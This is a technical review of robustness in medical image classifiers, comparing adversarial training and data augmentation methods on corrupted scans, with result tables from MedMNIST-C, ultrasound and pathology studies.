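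By the same reasoning as in the two-feature example, adversarial training raises overall accuracy only if enough images are corrupted. For OCT, it lowers accuracy by 10.3 points on clean images and raises it by 33.2 points on corrupted ones, so it raises overall accuracy when more than 24% of images are corrupted. For pathology slides, the threshold is 37%. These thresholds are based on the assumption that the clinic's corrupted images are as bad on average as those in MedMNIST-C.

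The pneumonia result supports distinguishing attacks from corruptions. The network trained only on nonrobust features did well on corrupted pneumonia X-rays, so features that a tiny attack can reverse may still remain predictive under ordinary noise or blur.

Nonrobust features may be less valuable than the drop in clean accuracy suggests, because adversarial training also makes the task harder for the network. The images were only 32 × 32 pixels, too small for much fine detail, and all the networks were convolutional. Mouton and colleagues also did not train any networks on the corruptions themselves, which might have given similar gains with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

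### Keeping the fragile features

In the two-feature example, a model that recognises noise can keep using texture. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, tried something similar with batch normalisation, the rescaling step in networks such as ResNet18. Their network used separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images but the same weights everywhere else.

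With a single set of layers, adversarial training significantly lowered AUC on two small datasets, one of knee MRI and one of lung CT. The drop was smaller on a dataset of 191,027 chest X-rays. With two sets of layers, AUC did not differ significantly between adversarial and standard training on any of the three datasets.

The study could have missed a modest drop in clean accuracy, because its main X-ray test set had only 202 images and its threshold for significance was strict (*p* < 0.001). Adversarially trained networks were still less accurate on pneumonia, which was rare in the training data. On X-rays from another institution, the network with two sets of layers did slightly worse than the standard one on some diagnoses, including an enlarged heart. The robustness also comes from the second set of layers, so in use something has to choose the right set for each image. This choice is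 harder for attacks designed to be invisible than for obvious noise.

Other medical results are mixed. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, ordinary adversarial training lowered the clean AUC for classifying kidney cancer only from 0.960 to 0.954. The version with two sets of layers scored 0.946, so separating the images did not help there. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports no significant loss in a network that stands in for human readers when hospitals choose CT settings.

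Losses in clean accuracy are often larger on everyday photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with standard ones and found average gaps in clean accuracy of 3.5 to 17.5 points between similar designs, depending on the dataset and type of attack. Among 98 models built to resist one common attack on CIFAR-10, the one closest to the best standard model combined a robust classifier with a standard one and was still 4.3 points behind.

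### Does distance between classes remove the trade-off?

The best-known argument against a necessary trade-off is geometric. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls classes *r*-separated if any two possible images from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. If classes are *r*-separated, a classifier that assigns each image to the class containing the nearest possible clean image is right on every clean image. It is also right on every image distorted by less than *r*, because that image is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other.

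They measured distance as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attacks in experiments usually change each pixel by at most 0.031. Three other photograph and digit collections were also well separated, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images. The classes in the task designed by Tsipras and colleagues aren't separated, because they follow bell curves that extend indefinitely and overlap.

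Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from training methods, particularly because robust networks do much better on their training images than on new ones. To reduce this gap, they tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout cut one robust method's loss of clean accuracy from 3.5 points to 1.5 on photographs of house numbers.

However, the proof that a good classifier exists does not show that a network can learn it from a limited set of examples. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that separated classes can still be poorly clustered. A new image may be far from the known examples of every class, including its own, so the nearest training image can have the wrong label.

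Siedel and colleagues tested the argument with random noise. The separation between classes in CIFAR-10 implies that noise of up to 0.106 per pixel need not lower accuracy. But training with noise of this strength lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 86.1%. Much milder noise, up to 0.01, gave 91.9%, an improvement too small to be statistically significant. On a simple dataset with two measurements per example, mild noise raised accuracy significantly, from 99.5% to 99.8%.

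The network trained with noise of 0.106 scored 88.2% on equally noisy test images, two points more than on clean ones. Adding noise to each clean image before classifying it would therefore have recovered about two of the 5.6 points lost. That part of the loss came from the network becoming too specialised in noisy images, since the clean images didn't lack the information needed to classify them.

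The separation argument applies less well to subtle diagnoses, because a small abnormality can change the correct label. In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) measured how close images with different labels can be. They used "label sharpness", which for two classes is one divided by the shortest distance between two such images. In estimates from 1,000 images per dataset, label sharpness was typically about 2.5 times as high in seven radiology datasets as in four non-medical ones. Networks trained on datasets with sharper labels also tended to be more vulnerable to attack, but the strength of this link varied widely between networks, and the researchers caution that other differences between the datasets may matter.

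The condition can fail when classes differ by only a small change to the image. Suppose, as an invented example, that a small tumour brightens 100 pixels of a 224 × 224 scan by 0.2 each. The straight-line distance between the scans with and without it (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) is 2. Faint noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 changes all 50,176 pixels and moves the scan by about 4.5, more than twice as far. The classes are therefore too close together to guarantee robustness to every change of that size, because an adversary allowed to make one could draw in the tumour.

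But random noise would almost never produce something that looks like a tumour. Averaged over the 100 pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.002, while the tumour changes the average by 0.2. A model could therefore classify the noisy images easily even though the classes fail the separation test. For subtle diagnoses, the argument offers little reassurance about attacks, but its failure doesn't mean that robustness to ordinary noise must reduce clean accuracy.

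### Three sources of clean cost

Some distortions permanently remove information, as when blur hides a thin fracture line, and this limits how accurate any model can be on the distorted image. It lowers clean accuracy only if the model also stops using fracture lines in sharp images. A larger network may help by better distinguishing blurred images from sharp ones, but not if the two look too similar.

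A network may lack the capacity, data or training time to learn a rule that works on both clean and distorted images, even if one exists. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks in which simple classifiers can be accurate, but only more complex ones can be robust to attacks. In some of these tasks, the robust classifier has to be exponentially more complex.

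Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved a complementary result for two-class tasks with no limit on the classifier's complexity. If an attack can move an image by at most *ε*, the best class boundary under attack stays close to the best one for clean images. The distance between them is at most proportional to *ε* if the clean boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. This supports the idea that limited capacity causes some of the loss in clean accuracy, but the theorem bounds how far the boundary moves, not how many patients are affected. The constants of proportionality depend on the data and can be large. With a finite training set, the guarantee needs on the order of 10¹⁵ or more examples for *ε* = 0.1 and an image of only 10 pixels.

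When data are scarce, training on altered images can lower clean accuracy even if every altered image has the correct label. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* with a simple model that predicts a number from weighted features. Suppose the true weights of two features are 1 and 0, and the original training data contain no information about either. Standard training leaves both weights at 0. Adding an example in which both features equal 1 requires the weights to sum to 1, so training picks the smallest weights that fit, 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second is further from it. If the features have variances of 1 and 10 among new cases, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. More examples would fix this by determining each weight separately.

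Evidence on the effect of more data is mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew, and Han and colleagues' medical results fit this pattern. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when data were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, but reduced it on larger sets. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies the amount of data as important, because the main difficulty is learning robust classifiers that work on new images.

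Adversarial training took Mouton and colleagues about ten times as much computation as standard training, so on some datasets they tried fewer settings for the robust networks. This may explain part of the drop in clean accuracy they measured.

**Some alterations change the evidence for the label.** Raghunathan and colleagues call an alteration consistent if each label is as probable given the altered image as given the original. Strong blur can break this condition. Suppose a training set has photographs of 100 healthy eyes and 100 eyes whose only sign of diabetic disease is a few microaneurysms, which blur can hide. Developers add a heavily blurred copy of each photograph and keep its label. The training set now has 300 photographs with no visible lesion: 100 clean and healthy, 100 blurred and healthy, and 100 blurred and diseased.

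If the model can't recognise blur, it should learn that an eye with no visible lesion has a one-in-three chance of disease. It would then give that probability to every healthy eye in a clean photograph, and a clinic that refers anyone above 30% would refer them all. A model that recognises blur would correctly give 0% for the clean photographs and 50% for the blurred ones. Developers can check for this problem before training by asking a specialist whether the disease is still visible in the altered images.

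## Which distortions does data augmentation protect against?

Data augmentation protects a model best against the distortions it trains on. Protection against other distortions is weaker and depends on how closely they resemble the ones in training. In some experiments on everyday photographs, training on noisy images made networks much worse at handling low-contrast images.

### How each method alters an image

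Di Salvo and colleagues designed a targeted augmentation that might blur a skin photograph labelled benign while keeping the label. For skin images, it chooses with equal probability among 15 corruptions and no change, so only about 6% of images reach the network unaltered.

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduced generic augmentation to two settings: the number of operations applied to each image, *N*, and the strength they all share, *M*. The program picks each operation with equal probability from 14 choices, which include rotating, shearing or shifting the image, changing its brightness, contrast, colour or sharpness, and leaving it unchanged. With *N* = 2, there are 14² = 196 possible sequences. A skin photograph labelled benign might come out slightly rotated and with stronger contrast, but it keeps its label. Some of the operations make little medical sense. For example,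 solarising inverts the brightest pixels and can turn pale skin dark, a distortion that dermatoscopes don't produce.

According to *mixup* (2017), MixUp's blending of images and labels encourages the network's predictions to change linearly between training examples. The setting *α* controls how strong the blending tends to be. Di Salvo and colleagues used 0.2, which gives one of the two images at least 90% of the weight in about two-thirds of blends, leaving the other only faintly visible.

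CutMix blends the labels by area. If a patch from a melanoma photograph covers 30% of a benign photograph, the label becomes 30% malignant, even if the patch shows only healthy skin. CutMix leaves the pixels as sharp, bright and clean as before, so there is no obvious reason for it to protect against blur, noise or poor exposure.

AugMix alters the photograph in three steps:

1. The program sends three copies of the image through separate chains, each with one to three random operations.
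2. It averages the three results pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. It blends this average with the original photograph, again in random proportions.

In symbols, with chain weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ and a weight *m* for the original image,

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.80 in the original and 0.60, 0.75 and 0.20 after the three chains. With chain weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.565. If *m* is 0.4, the final brightness is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.565, or about 0.66. A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable, but blending keeps the result closer to the original.

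*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10-C, a distorted version of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Averaged over four networks, the error was 29.0% with standard training, 30.3% with CutMix, 23.5% with MixUp and 12.5% with AugMix. The AugMix networks were also trained with its consistency loss, so the mixed images may not account for the whole difference. *CutMix* (2019) reports better robustness than standard training, but CutMix showed no such improvement on these corruptions.

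### The MedMNIST-C augmentation experiment

Di Salvo and colleagues compared augmentation methods on all 12 MedMNIST-C datasets. For each method and dataset, they trained a ResNet18 three times and measured its AUC on the corrupted test images. They limited RandAugment to one operation per image, to match their own method, and left out AugMix because it combines several operations.

They tested targeted augmentation in two ways. In the first, they trained the network on every corruption in the test set. In the second, they held each family of corruptions out of training in turn and tested the network on that family. The table shows AUC without augmentation, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the gain in points from each method. The datasets are ordered by training set size, smallest first.

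| Images | No augmentation | CutMix | MixUp | RandAugment | Targeted, family held out | Targeted, all families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 73.4 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +6.7 | +8.5 | +12.7 |
| Retinal photographs | 70.8 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +3.2 | +3.2 | +8.5 |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 84.7 | +7.1 | +5.1 | +8.7 | +7.9 | +12.6 |
| Skin lesions | 78.1 | −0.7 | +3.0 | +4.1 | +6.8 | +16.3 |
| Blood cells | 97.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +1.3 | +0.4 | +2.1 |
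| Abdominal CT, coronal | 91.5 | +1.1 | +5.0 | +4.0 | +2.2 | +7.6 |
| Abdominal CT, sagittal | 89.9 | +2.2 | +2.9 | +4.8 | +3.9 | +7.8 |
| Abdominal CT, axial | 92.0 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +2.2 | +2.1 | +7.4 |
| Chest X-rays, 14 findings | 66.2 | not run | not run | +3.2 | +4.7 | +10.1 |
| Pathology slides | 92.5 | −1.5 | +3.4 | +4.3 | +3.2 | +7.2 |
| Retinal OCT | 89.3 | −0.8 | +2.0 | +3.4 | +4.5 | +9.2 |
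| Kidney cells | 82.8 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +9.3 |
| **Mean** | 84.1 | +1.0 | +2.7 | +3.9 | +4.0 | +9.2 |

The 9.2-point gain is a guide for developers who know which distortions the clinic will produce and can simulate them accurately. For an unanticipated family of distortions, the better guide is the 4.0-point gain, which is almost the same as RandAugment's 3.9. The held-out version beat RandAugment on five datasets, tied on one and lost on six. Imitating real artefacts therefore gave little or no extra protection against artefacts of a different kind.

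RandAugment had one advantage in this comparison. Its brightness and contrast operations resemble some of the test corruptions, and its sharpness operation can soften an image, somewhat like blur. The held-out networks, by contrast, had not trained on any distortions from the family used to test them.

Training on the tested family of distortions helped much more on some datasets than on others. On skin lesions, AUC rose from 78.1 to 94.4 when training included every family, but only to 84.9 when the tested family was held out. Holding out the tested family cut the gain from 9.3 points to 0.9 on kidney cells, but only from 12.7 to 8.5 on breast ultrasound. The variety of corruptions doesn't explain the difference between these two datasets, because each has only one type of noise and one type of blur.

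The size of the training set is a more likely explanation. The ultrasound dataset has 546 training images and the kidney cell dataset has 165,466. Almost any augmentation can help a network trained on only a few hundred examples, because it makes them harder to memorise. RandAugment followed the same pattern, with gains of 6.7 points on ultrasound and 0.8 on kidney cells. Some of the ultrasound gain may therefore be a general improvement that would also appear on clean images. The table doesn't give clean AUCs for the augmented networks, so we can't tell whether augmentation improved or reduced their performance on clean images, or by how much.

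CutMix lowered AUC on four datasets, which might be expected because it leaves image quality unchanged. MixUp did better than its average on two of the three CT datasets, where it gained more than twice as much as the held-out version of targeted augmentation. Di Salvo and colleagues reported averages over all the corruptions in each dataset, so we can't tell whether MixUp helped there against noise, blur or another corruption.

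### Seen and unseen distortions

Experiments on non-medical images also show that training on many distortions may not protect against a new one. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, trained a network on 30 of 31 distortions of handwritten digits, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each distortion. Average accuracy on the missing distortion rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, compared with 98.0% when the network was trained on all 31. The effect varied by distortion, with accuracy rising from 56.3% to 87.4% on shifted digits but falling from 91.5% to 75.4% on digits crossed by an inverted stripe.

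Transfer can look much better when training still includes distortions similar to the one left out. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) also left out one corruption at a time, using CIFAR-10. Accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 72.7% to 94.5%, but the network had trained on other kinds of blur. Accuracy in fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, though it had less room to improve. Di Salvo and colleagues ran a harder test by leaving out the whole family of related distortions.

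It can also be hard to decide what counts as unseen. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the AugMix operations that overlapped with the test corruptions. But Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, point out that posterising, which remained, looks similar to JPEG compression, one of the test corruptions. Posterising reduces the number of brightness levels, so smooth areas break up into visible steps.

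### Fine detail and coarse structure

Yin and colleagues proposed an explanation for why training on one distortion helps against some others but harms performance on the rest. Any image is a sum of broad waves (low frequencies), which carry coarse structure such as the outline of a lung, and narrow waves (high frequencies), which carry fine detail such as a hairline fracture. Everyday photographs consist mostly of coarse structure, so Gaussian noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, overwhelms their fine detail first. Blur removes fine detail.

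A contrast change is different. It moves every pixel towards or away from the average brightness *μ*, so a pixel of brightness *x* becomes $\mu + c(x-\mu)$, where *c* is below 1 for low contrast. The change in the pixel is

$$(c-1)(x-\mu).$$

This is a scaled copy of the image with its average brightness removed. It has the same mixture of coarse and fine patterns as the image, so most of the change is coarse.

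A network trained on noisy images should learn to rely less on fine detail and more on coarse structure. According to the frequency account, this helps it handle other noise and some blur but makes it more vulnerable to distortions of coarse structure, such as fog and low contrast.

Yin and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise of varying strength to every training image. Rusak and colleagues challenged the idea that noise training does little against other distortions. They took a network trained on clean photographs and trained it further with noise on half the images in each batch. Of the many noise strengths they tried, a single, fairly high one worked best. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from each kind of noise training. All the images were everyday photographs.

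| Test corruption | Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Yin and colleagues, ImageNet | Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | +24.6 | +25.3 | +32 |
| Glass blur | +23.7 | +10.3 | +11 |
| Defocus blur | −0.9 | +2.7 | +8 |
| Zoom blur | +1.2 | −0.1 | +6 |
| Motion blur | −3.6 | not tested | +4 |
| Pixelation | +16.7 | +3.5 | +10 |
| JPEG compression | +10.7 | +3.7 | +9 |
| Brightness | −2.5 | −2.9 | 0 |
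| Contrast | −25.2 | −8.7 | 0 |
| Fog | −18.0 | −9.8 | −2 |

Rusak and colleagues showed that noise training can also help with distortions other than noise. Average accuracy on distorted photographs, excluding those with noise, rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy improved mainly on blur and digital corruptions, which mostly affect fine detail, but stayed the same on contrast and fell slightly on fog. These results fit the frequency account fairly well. They differ from the 2019 results mainly in showing that noise training doesn't have to cause a large loss of accuracy under low contrast.

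Keeping half the images clean may explain the difference, because the network still has to use fine detail when it is available. But Rusak and colleagues also used a different noise strength and tested on compressed copies of the distorted photographs, whereas Yin and colleagues applied the distortions directly. We can't tell from this comparison which change mattered most.

Other experiments support the idea that frequency matters. Yin and colleagues used no noise in training a CIFAR-10 network, but placed a filter in front of it to remove fine detail from every image. Accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 72.7% to 89.3%, while accuracy under contrast changes fell from 82.3% to 69.2%. When they added only the lowest-frequency noise to the test images, a network with standard training made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

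Low contrast may also cause trouble for a simpler reason. Cutting contrast to a fifth of its original level shrinks a brightness change of 0.3 at an edge to 0.06. The CIFAR-10 network was trained with noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, so it may have learned to treat such small differences as noise.

A distortion's frequencies don't always predict whether augmentation will protect against it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same balance of frequencies as fog. Under the strongest fog, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a network with standard training. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse structure, because coarse structure makes up most of the image.

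Training with a realistic coarse distortion, such as a contrast change, works better. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) took a network trained with AugMix on 100 classes of photographs and trained it further with contrast changes. It made fewer errors under fog, frost, brightness changes and some kinds of noise, but more under blur. When they used Gaussian noise and blur instead, the network improved on fine-detail distortions but got worse on coarse ones and slightly less accurate on clean images. Average error on corrupted images fell from 40.9% to 39.1% with contrast changes and to 32.5% with noise and blur. That average depends on the benchmark's mix of distortions, so a clinic whose main problem is poor exposure might still do better with contrast changes.

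The balance may also be less favourable in medicine than in photography. A network can recognise a lorry from its outline, but a microaneurysm or a hairline fracture has little coarse structure, so a network that learns to ignore fine detail could miss both.

### Mixing many kinds of alteration

More varied augmentation can avoid some of these losses. Yin and colleagues tested a version of AutoAugment, which automatically searches for a good set of operations, with the brightness and contrast changes removed. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 86.1% and improved results for every corruption except pixelation. Accuracy under contrast changes rose from 82.3% to 95.3%, whereas noise training had lowered it to 57.0%.

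AugMix also improves accuracy across families of distortion. In the comparison by Rusak and colleagues, it raised a ResNet50's accuracy on distorted ImageNet photographs from 29% to 41% under Gaussian noise, from 39% to 54% under motion blur and from 39% to 51% under contrast changes. Accuracy in fog rose by only one percentage point. AugMix had no direct contrast operation in training, but two of its operations, autocontrast and equalise, also stretch the range of brightness in an image, so the contrast gain is not purely transfer.

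*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) tested which parts of AugMix matter. A network trained with ordinary flips and crops misclassified 27.0% of CIFAR-10-C images. AugMix limited to rotating, shearing and shifting reduced this to 15.2%, even though none of these operations resembles noise or blur. The full set of usual AugMix operations reduced it to 10.9%. Every AugMix version used the consistency loss, which may explain part of the improvement seen with geometric operations alone.

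Soklaski and colleagues then added wave patterns of many widths to the list of operations, and the error fell further, to 9.9%. On a related benchmark with 100 classes, the waves helped most against noise and digital corruptions but made results somewhat worse on contrast changes and impulse noise. By comparison, adding brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness operations, which directly overlap with the test, left the CIFAR-10-C error at 10.9%, so a longer list of operations is not always more useful. They recommend testing the wave patterns on medical images, where alterations designed for photographs may be unsuitable.

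### Noisy ultrasound and four radiologists

Medical evidence for or against the frequency account is indirect. In their held-out runs, Di Salvo and colleagues trained one set of networks on noise and blur, then tested them on colour and intensity changes that were absent from training. Those results could provide evidence, but they published only the average over families. Mouton and colleagues' adversarial training, which Yin and colleagues would expect to have an effect similar to noise training, improved average accuracy on most of the medical datasets they tried, but this average does not separate contrast from noise either.

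A breast ultrasound study tests transfer to the noise family more directly. *DreamOn* (Lerch, Huber and colleagues, 2024) trained ResNet-18 networks to classify scans as normal, benign or malignant, without adding noise to the training images. It then tested them under Gaussian, speckle and salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise, each at six levels, with the intensity doubling at every level.

The DreamOn study compared several kinds of augmentation. One combined flips, small rotations, and brightness and contrast changes. Two others were MixUp and Manifold Mixup, which blends the network's internal signals instead of the pixels. The study's own method, DreamOn, uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to make images realistic enough to fool another. The researchers used the trained network to generate scans between two classes, such as 20% benign and 80% malignant, and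 labeled each scan with those proportions. They hoped that training on many borderline cases would give the classifier a more reliable boundary between classes.

Four radiologists also classified scans with Gaussian noise. The balanced accuracies below are for the three strongest noise levels, and the networks' figures are medians of five training runs. Guessing would give 33.3%.

| | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
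|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 66.7% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| DreamOn | 55.1% | 44.7% | 45.3% |
| Manifold Mixup | 53.1% | 46.9% | 40.0% |
| MixUp | 54.4% | 38.0% | 34.0% |
| Flips, rotation, brightness and contrast | 51.8% | 35.3% | 33.3% |
| No augmentation | 44.2% | 41.3% | 34.7% |

DreamOn roughly halved the gap between the unaugmented network and the radiologists at level 4, from 22.5 to 11.6 points, but a large gap remained at every level. It had the best median among the networks in six of the nine high-noise tests across all three types of noise. Generated scans that each belonged to a single class gave no clear benefit on average over no augmentation, which suggests that the borderline cases mattered more than the extra images.

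The other methods helped only when the noise was not too strong. At level 4, MixUp and the combination of flips, rotation, brightness and contrast both beat no augmentation under all three types of noise. At levels 5 and 6, MixUp did worse than no augmentation in all six tests, and the combination did worse in five. But DreamOn was less accurate than these methods on clean and mildly noisy scans. Even for noise alone, the best choice therefore depends on how much noise a clinic expects.

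A combination that includes contrast changes helped at level 4, a benefit similar to what Saikia and colleagues found for some noise in photographs. But flips and rotations could equally be responsible for the benefit. The augmented networks also trained on 1,200 images, half of them altered, while the unaugmented network trained on only the 600 originals.

The study also used only 90 test scans, so chance could easily move a single accuracy figure by five points. The radiologists classified only 30 scans at each noise level. They did worse than the networks on clean scans, and their accuracy rose between levels 1 and 3, though the noise is unlikely to have caused that rise. Their lead at the strongest noise levels is more convincing because it is large and consistent, and even the least accurate radiologist beat every network there.

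Lerch and colleagues did not train a network on noisy scans, which would have been the most useful comparison. The MedMNIST-C experiment suggests that such training could help considerably if the simulated noise matched the test noise. The DreamOn study also did not test blur or contrast changes, so its results don't show whether DreamOn protects against distortions other than noise.

### The network also matters

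It is risky to compare augmentation methods across studies that use different networks. Shehu and colleagues' tests of LiteMed-ViT, their very small transformer, show how much the choice of network can matter. They used the same kinds of alteration for every network on a given dataset and kept the MedMNIST-C images out of training. These are the average accuracies over all corruptions and severities:

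| Network | Blood cells | Skin lesions | Pathology slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteMed-ViT | 75.6% | 71.7% | 78.0% |
| ResNet18 | 72.5% | 72.4% | 79.1% |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 72.8% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 66.3% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 66.0% | 69.2% | 73.3% |

On blood cells, LiteMed-ViT was more than nine points ahead of MobileNetV3-Small. On skin lesions, its average lead over the three compact convolutional networks was smaller, but it lost only 4.7 points as distortion severity rose from 1 to 5, while the other four networks lost 7.4 to 9.5. Its design may not be the only reason for these results, because Shehu and colleagues also trained it to imitate ResNet18's predictions and corrected for rare classes.

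Colour augmentation may help. The pathology networks were trained with colour changes and the blood cell networks were not, and both were tested on the same types of corruption. ResNet18 kept 87% of its clean accuracy on corrupted pathology slides and 75% on corrupted blood cell images, while LiteMed-ViT kept 88% and 80%. This is weak evidence, because classifying tissue and classifying blood cells are different problems. Training the same pathology network with and without the colour changes, and reporting results for each type of corruption separately, would be a much better test.

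### Augmentation types by corruption family

Little of the evidence in the table below about particular distortion families comes from medicine. An asterisk marks a result from everyday photographs only. A dash means that none of the studies above reported a separate result for that family, although other studies may have. The first column of results gives the average gain in AUC on MedMNIST-C across all families.

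| Augmentation | MedMNIST-C average | Noise | Blur | Colour and intensity | Digital | Specific to imaging method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, all families in training | +9.2 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Targeted, tested family held out | +4.0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| RandAugment | +3.9 | – | – | – | – | – |
| MixUp | +2.7 | helps unless noise is very strong (ultrasound) | – | – | – | – |
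| CutMix | +1.0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Flips, rotation, brightness and contrast | – | helps unless noise is very strong (ultrasound) | – | – | – | – |
| DreamOn | – | helps against strong noise (ultrasound) | – | – | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | – | helps* | mixed to helpful* | harmful to neutral* | helps* | – |
| Contrast changes | – | helps against some types* | harms* | helps* | – | – |
| AugMix | – | helps* | helps* | helps* | helps* | – |

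## How much clean accuracy does augmentation cost?

In tests on medical images, the effect of augmentation on clean accuracy ranges from a gain to a loss of more than ten percentage points. A method that doesn't reduce clean accuracy on one dataset can reduce it substantially on another. On skin lesions, the measured effect also depends on whether researchers use accuracy or balanced accuracy.

### Eight methods on slides and skin lesions

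The most direct comparison is in Gong's bachelor's thesis (University of Bamberg, April 2026), which was supervised by two of the researchers who created MedMNIST-C. Gong trained networks on MedMNIST's pathology slides and skin lesions, at 28 × 28 pixels, and tested them on both clean and corrupted images. The baseline networks were trained on images that were only cropped and flipped, which is close to standard training. The eight corruptions were defocus blur, motion blur, JPEG compression, pixelation, and higher and lower brightness and contrast, but noise was not tested.

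Three of the methods are new here. StyleAug repaints an image with different textures and colours but keeps its shapes. DiffuseMix blends in variants made by an AI image generator. Random erasing covers a rectangle of the image, and Gong paired it with small rotations. These are the results for ResNet-18 on pathology slides, with the best corrupted accuracy first:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Clean calibration error | Corrupted calibration error |
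|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 86.0% | 85.8% | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| AutoAugment | 79.7% | 83.4% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| AugMix | 78.0% | 78.5% | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| StyleAug | 73.6% | 75.6% | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| MixUp | 85.7% | 66.6% | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Crops and flips only | 84.5% | 59.8% | 9.8 | 35.1 |
| Rotation and erasing | 76.2% | 55.0% | 13.9 | 37.1 |
| CutMix | 81.3% | 53.8% | 6.3 | 21.9 |
| DiffuseMix | 75.6% | 53.8% | 15.6 | 39.7 |

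RandAugment raised accuracy on corrupted slides by 26 points without lowering accuracy on clean ones. Six of the other methods lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 11 points, and three of those six also lowered accuracy on corrupted slides.

RandAugment's 1.5-point gain in clean accuracy may be partly due to the change of clinical centre between the training and test slides, because tolerating colour changes would help a classifier handle slides from a new centre. On slides from the original centre, RandAugment might have slightly reduced clean accuracy.

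Models trained with AutoAugment, AugMix or StyleAug did better on corrupted slides than on clean ones. They had probably become too specialised in altered images, like the noise-trained network of Siedel and colleagues.

### Why balanced accuracy changes the answer

Skin lesions give a different picture. These are ResNet-18's results, in the same order:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Clean balanced accuracy | Corrupted balanced accuracy |
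|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 74.3% | 73.3% | 45.7% | 44.2% |
| AutoAugment | 73.0% | 73.1% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| AugMix | 71.4% | 71.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| StyleAug | 71.5% | 72.4% | 42.0% | 37.8% |
| MixUp | 76.8% | 72.5% | 48.7% | 39.7% |
| Crops and flips only | 74.7% | 71.2% | 54.1% | 44.7% |
| Rotation and erasing | 75.1% | 70.9% | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| CutMix | 75.7% | 70.9% | 39.4% | 36.8% |
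| DiffuseMix | 72.1% | 71.1% | 43.4% | 39.0% |

RandAugment raised plain accuracy by 2.1 points on corrupted images and lowered it by 0.4 on clean ones. But it lowered balanced accuracy by 8.4 points on clean images and did not improve it on corrupted ones. Most of the loss on rarer lesions doesn't show up in plain accuracy because ordinary moles make up about two-thirds of the test images. The gap between the two measures was largest for CutMix, which raised plain accuracy on clean images by one point but lowered balanced accuracy on them by almost 15.

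Some of this loss could be due to chance. The most common skin class has about 59 times as many training images as the rarest, according to *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026), a study of colour augmentation. If the test set has the same proportions, the rarest class has about 23 test images, and one error among them would change balanced accuracy by 0.6 points. Gong's tables also don't give the spread between training runs. But seven of the eight methods lost at least five points of clean balanced accuracy, which is hard to explain by a few misclassified images.

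The training recipe may have contributed to the drop in clean accuracy. Gong chose the learning rate using the baseline networks, then used the same rate and number of passes through the data for every method. Networks that train on heavily altered images may need longer to learn the rare classes, so tuning each method separately might make the drop smaller.

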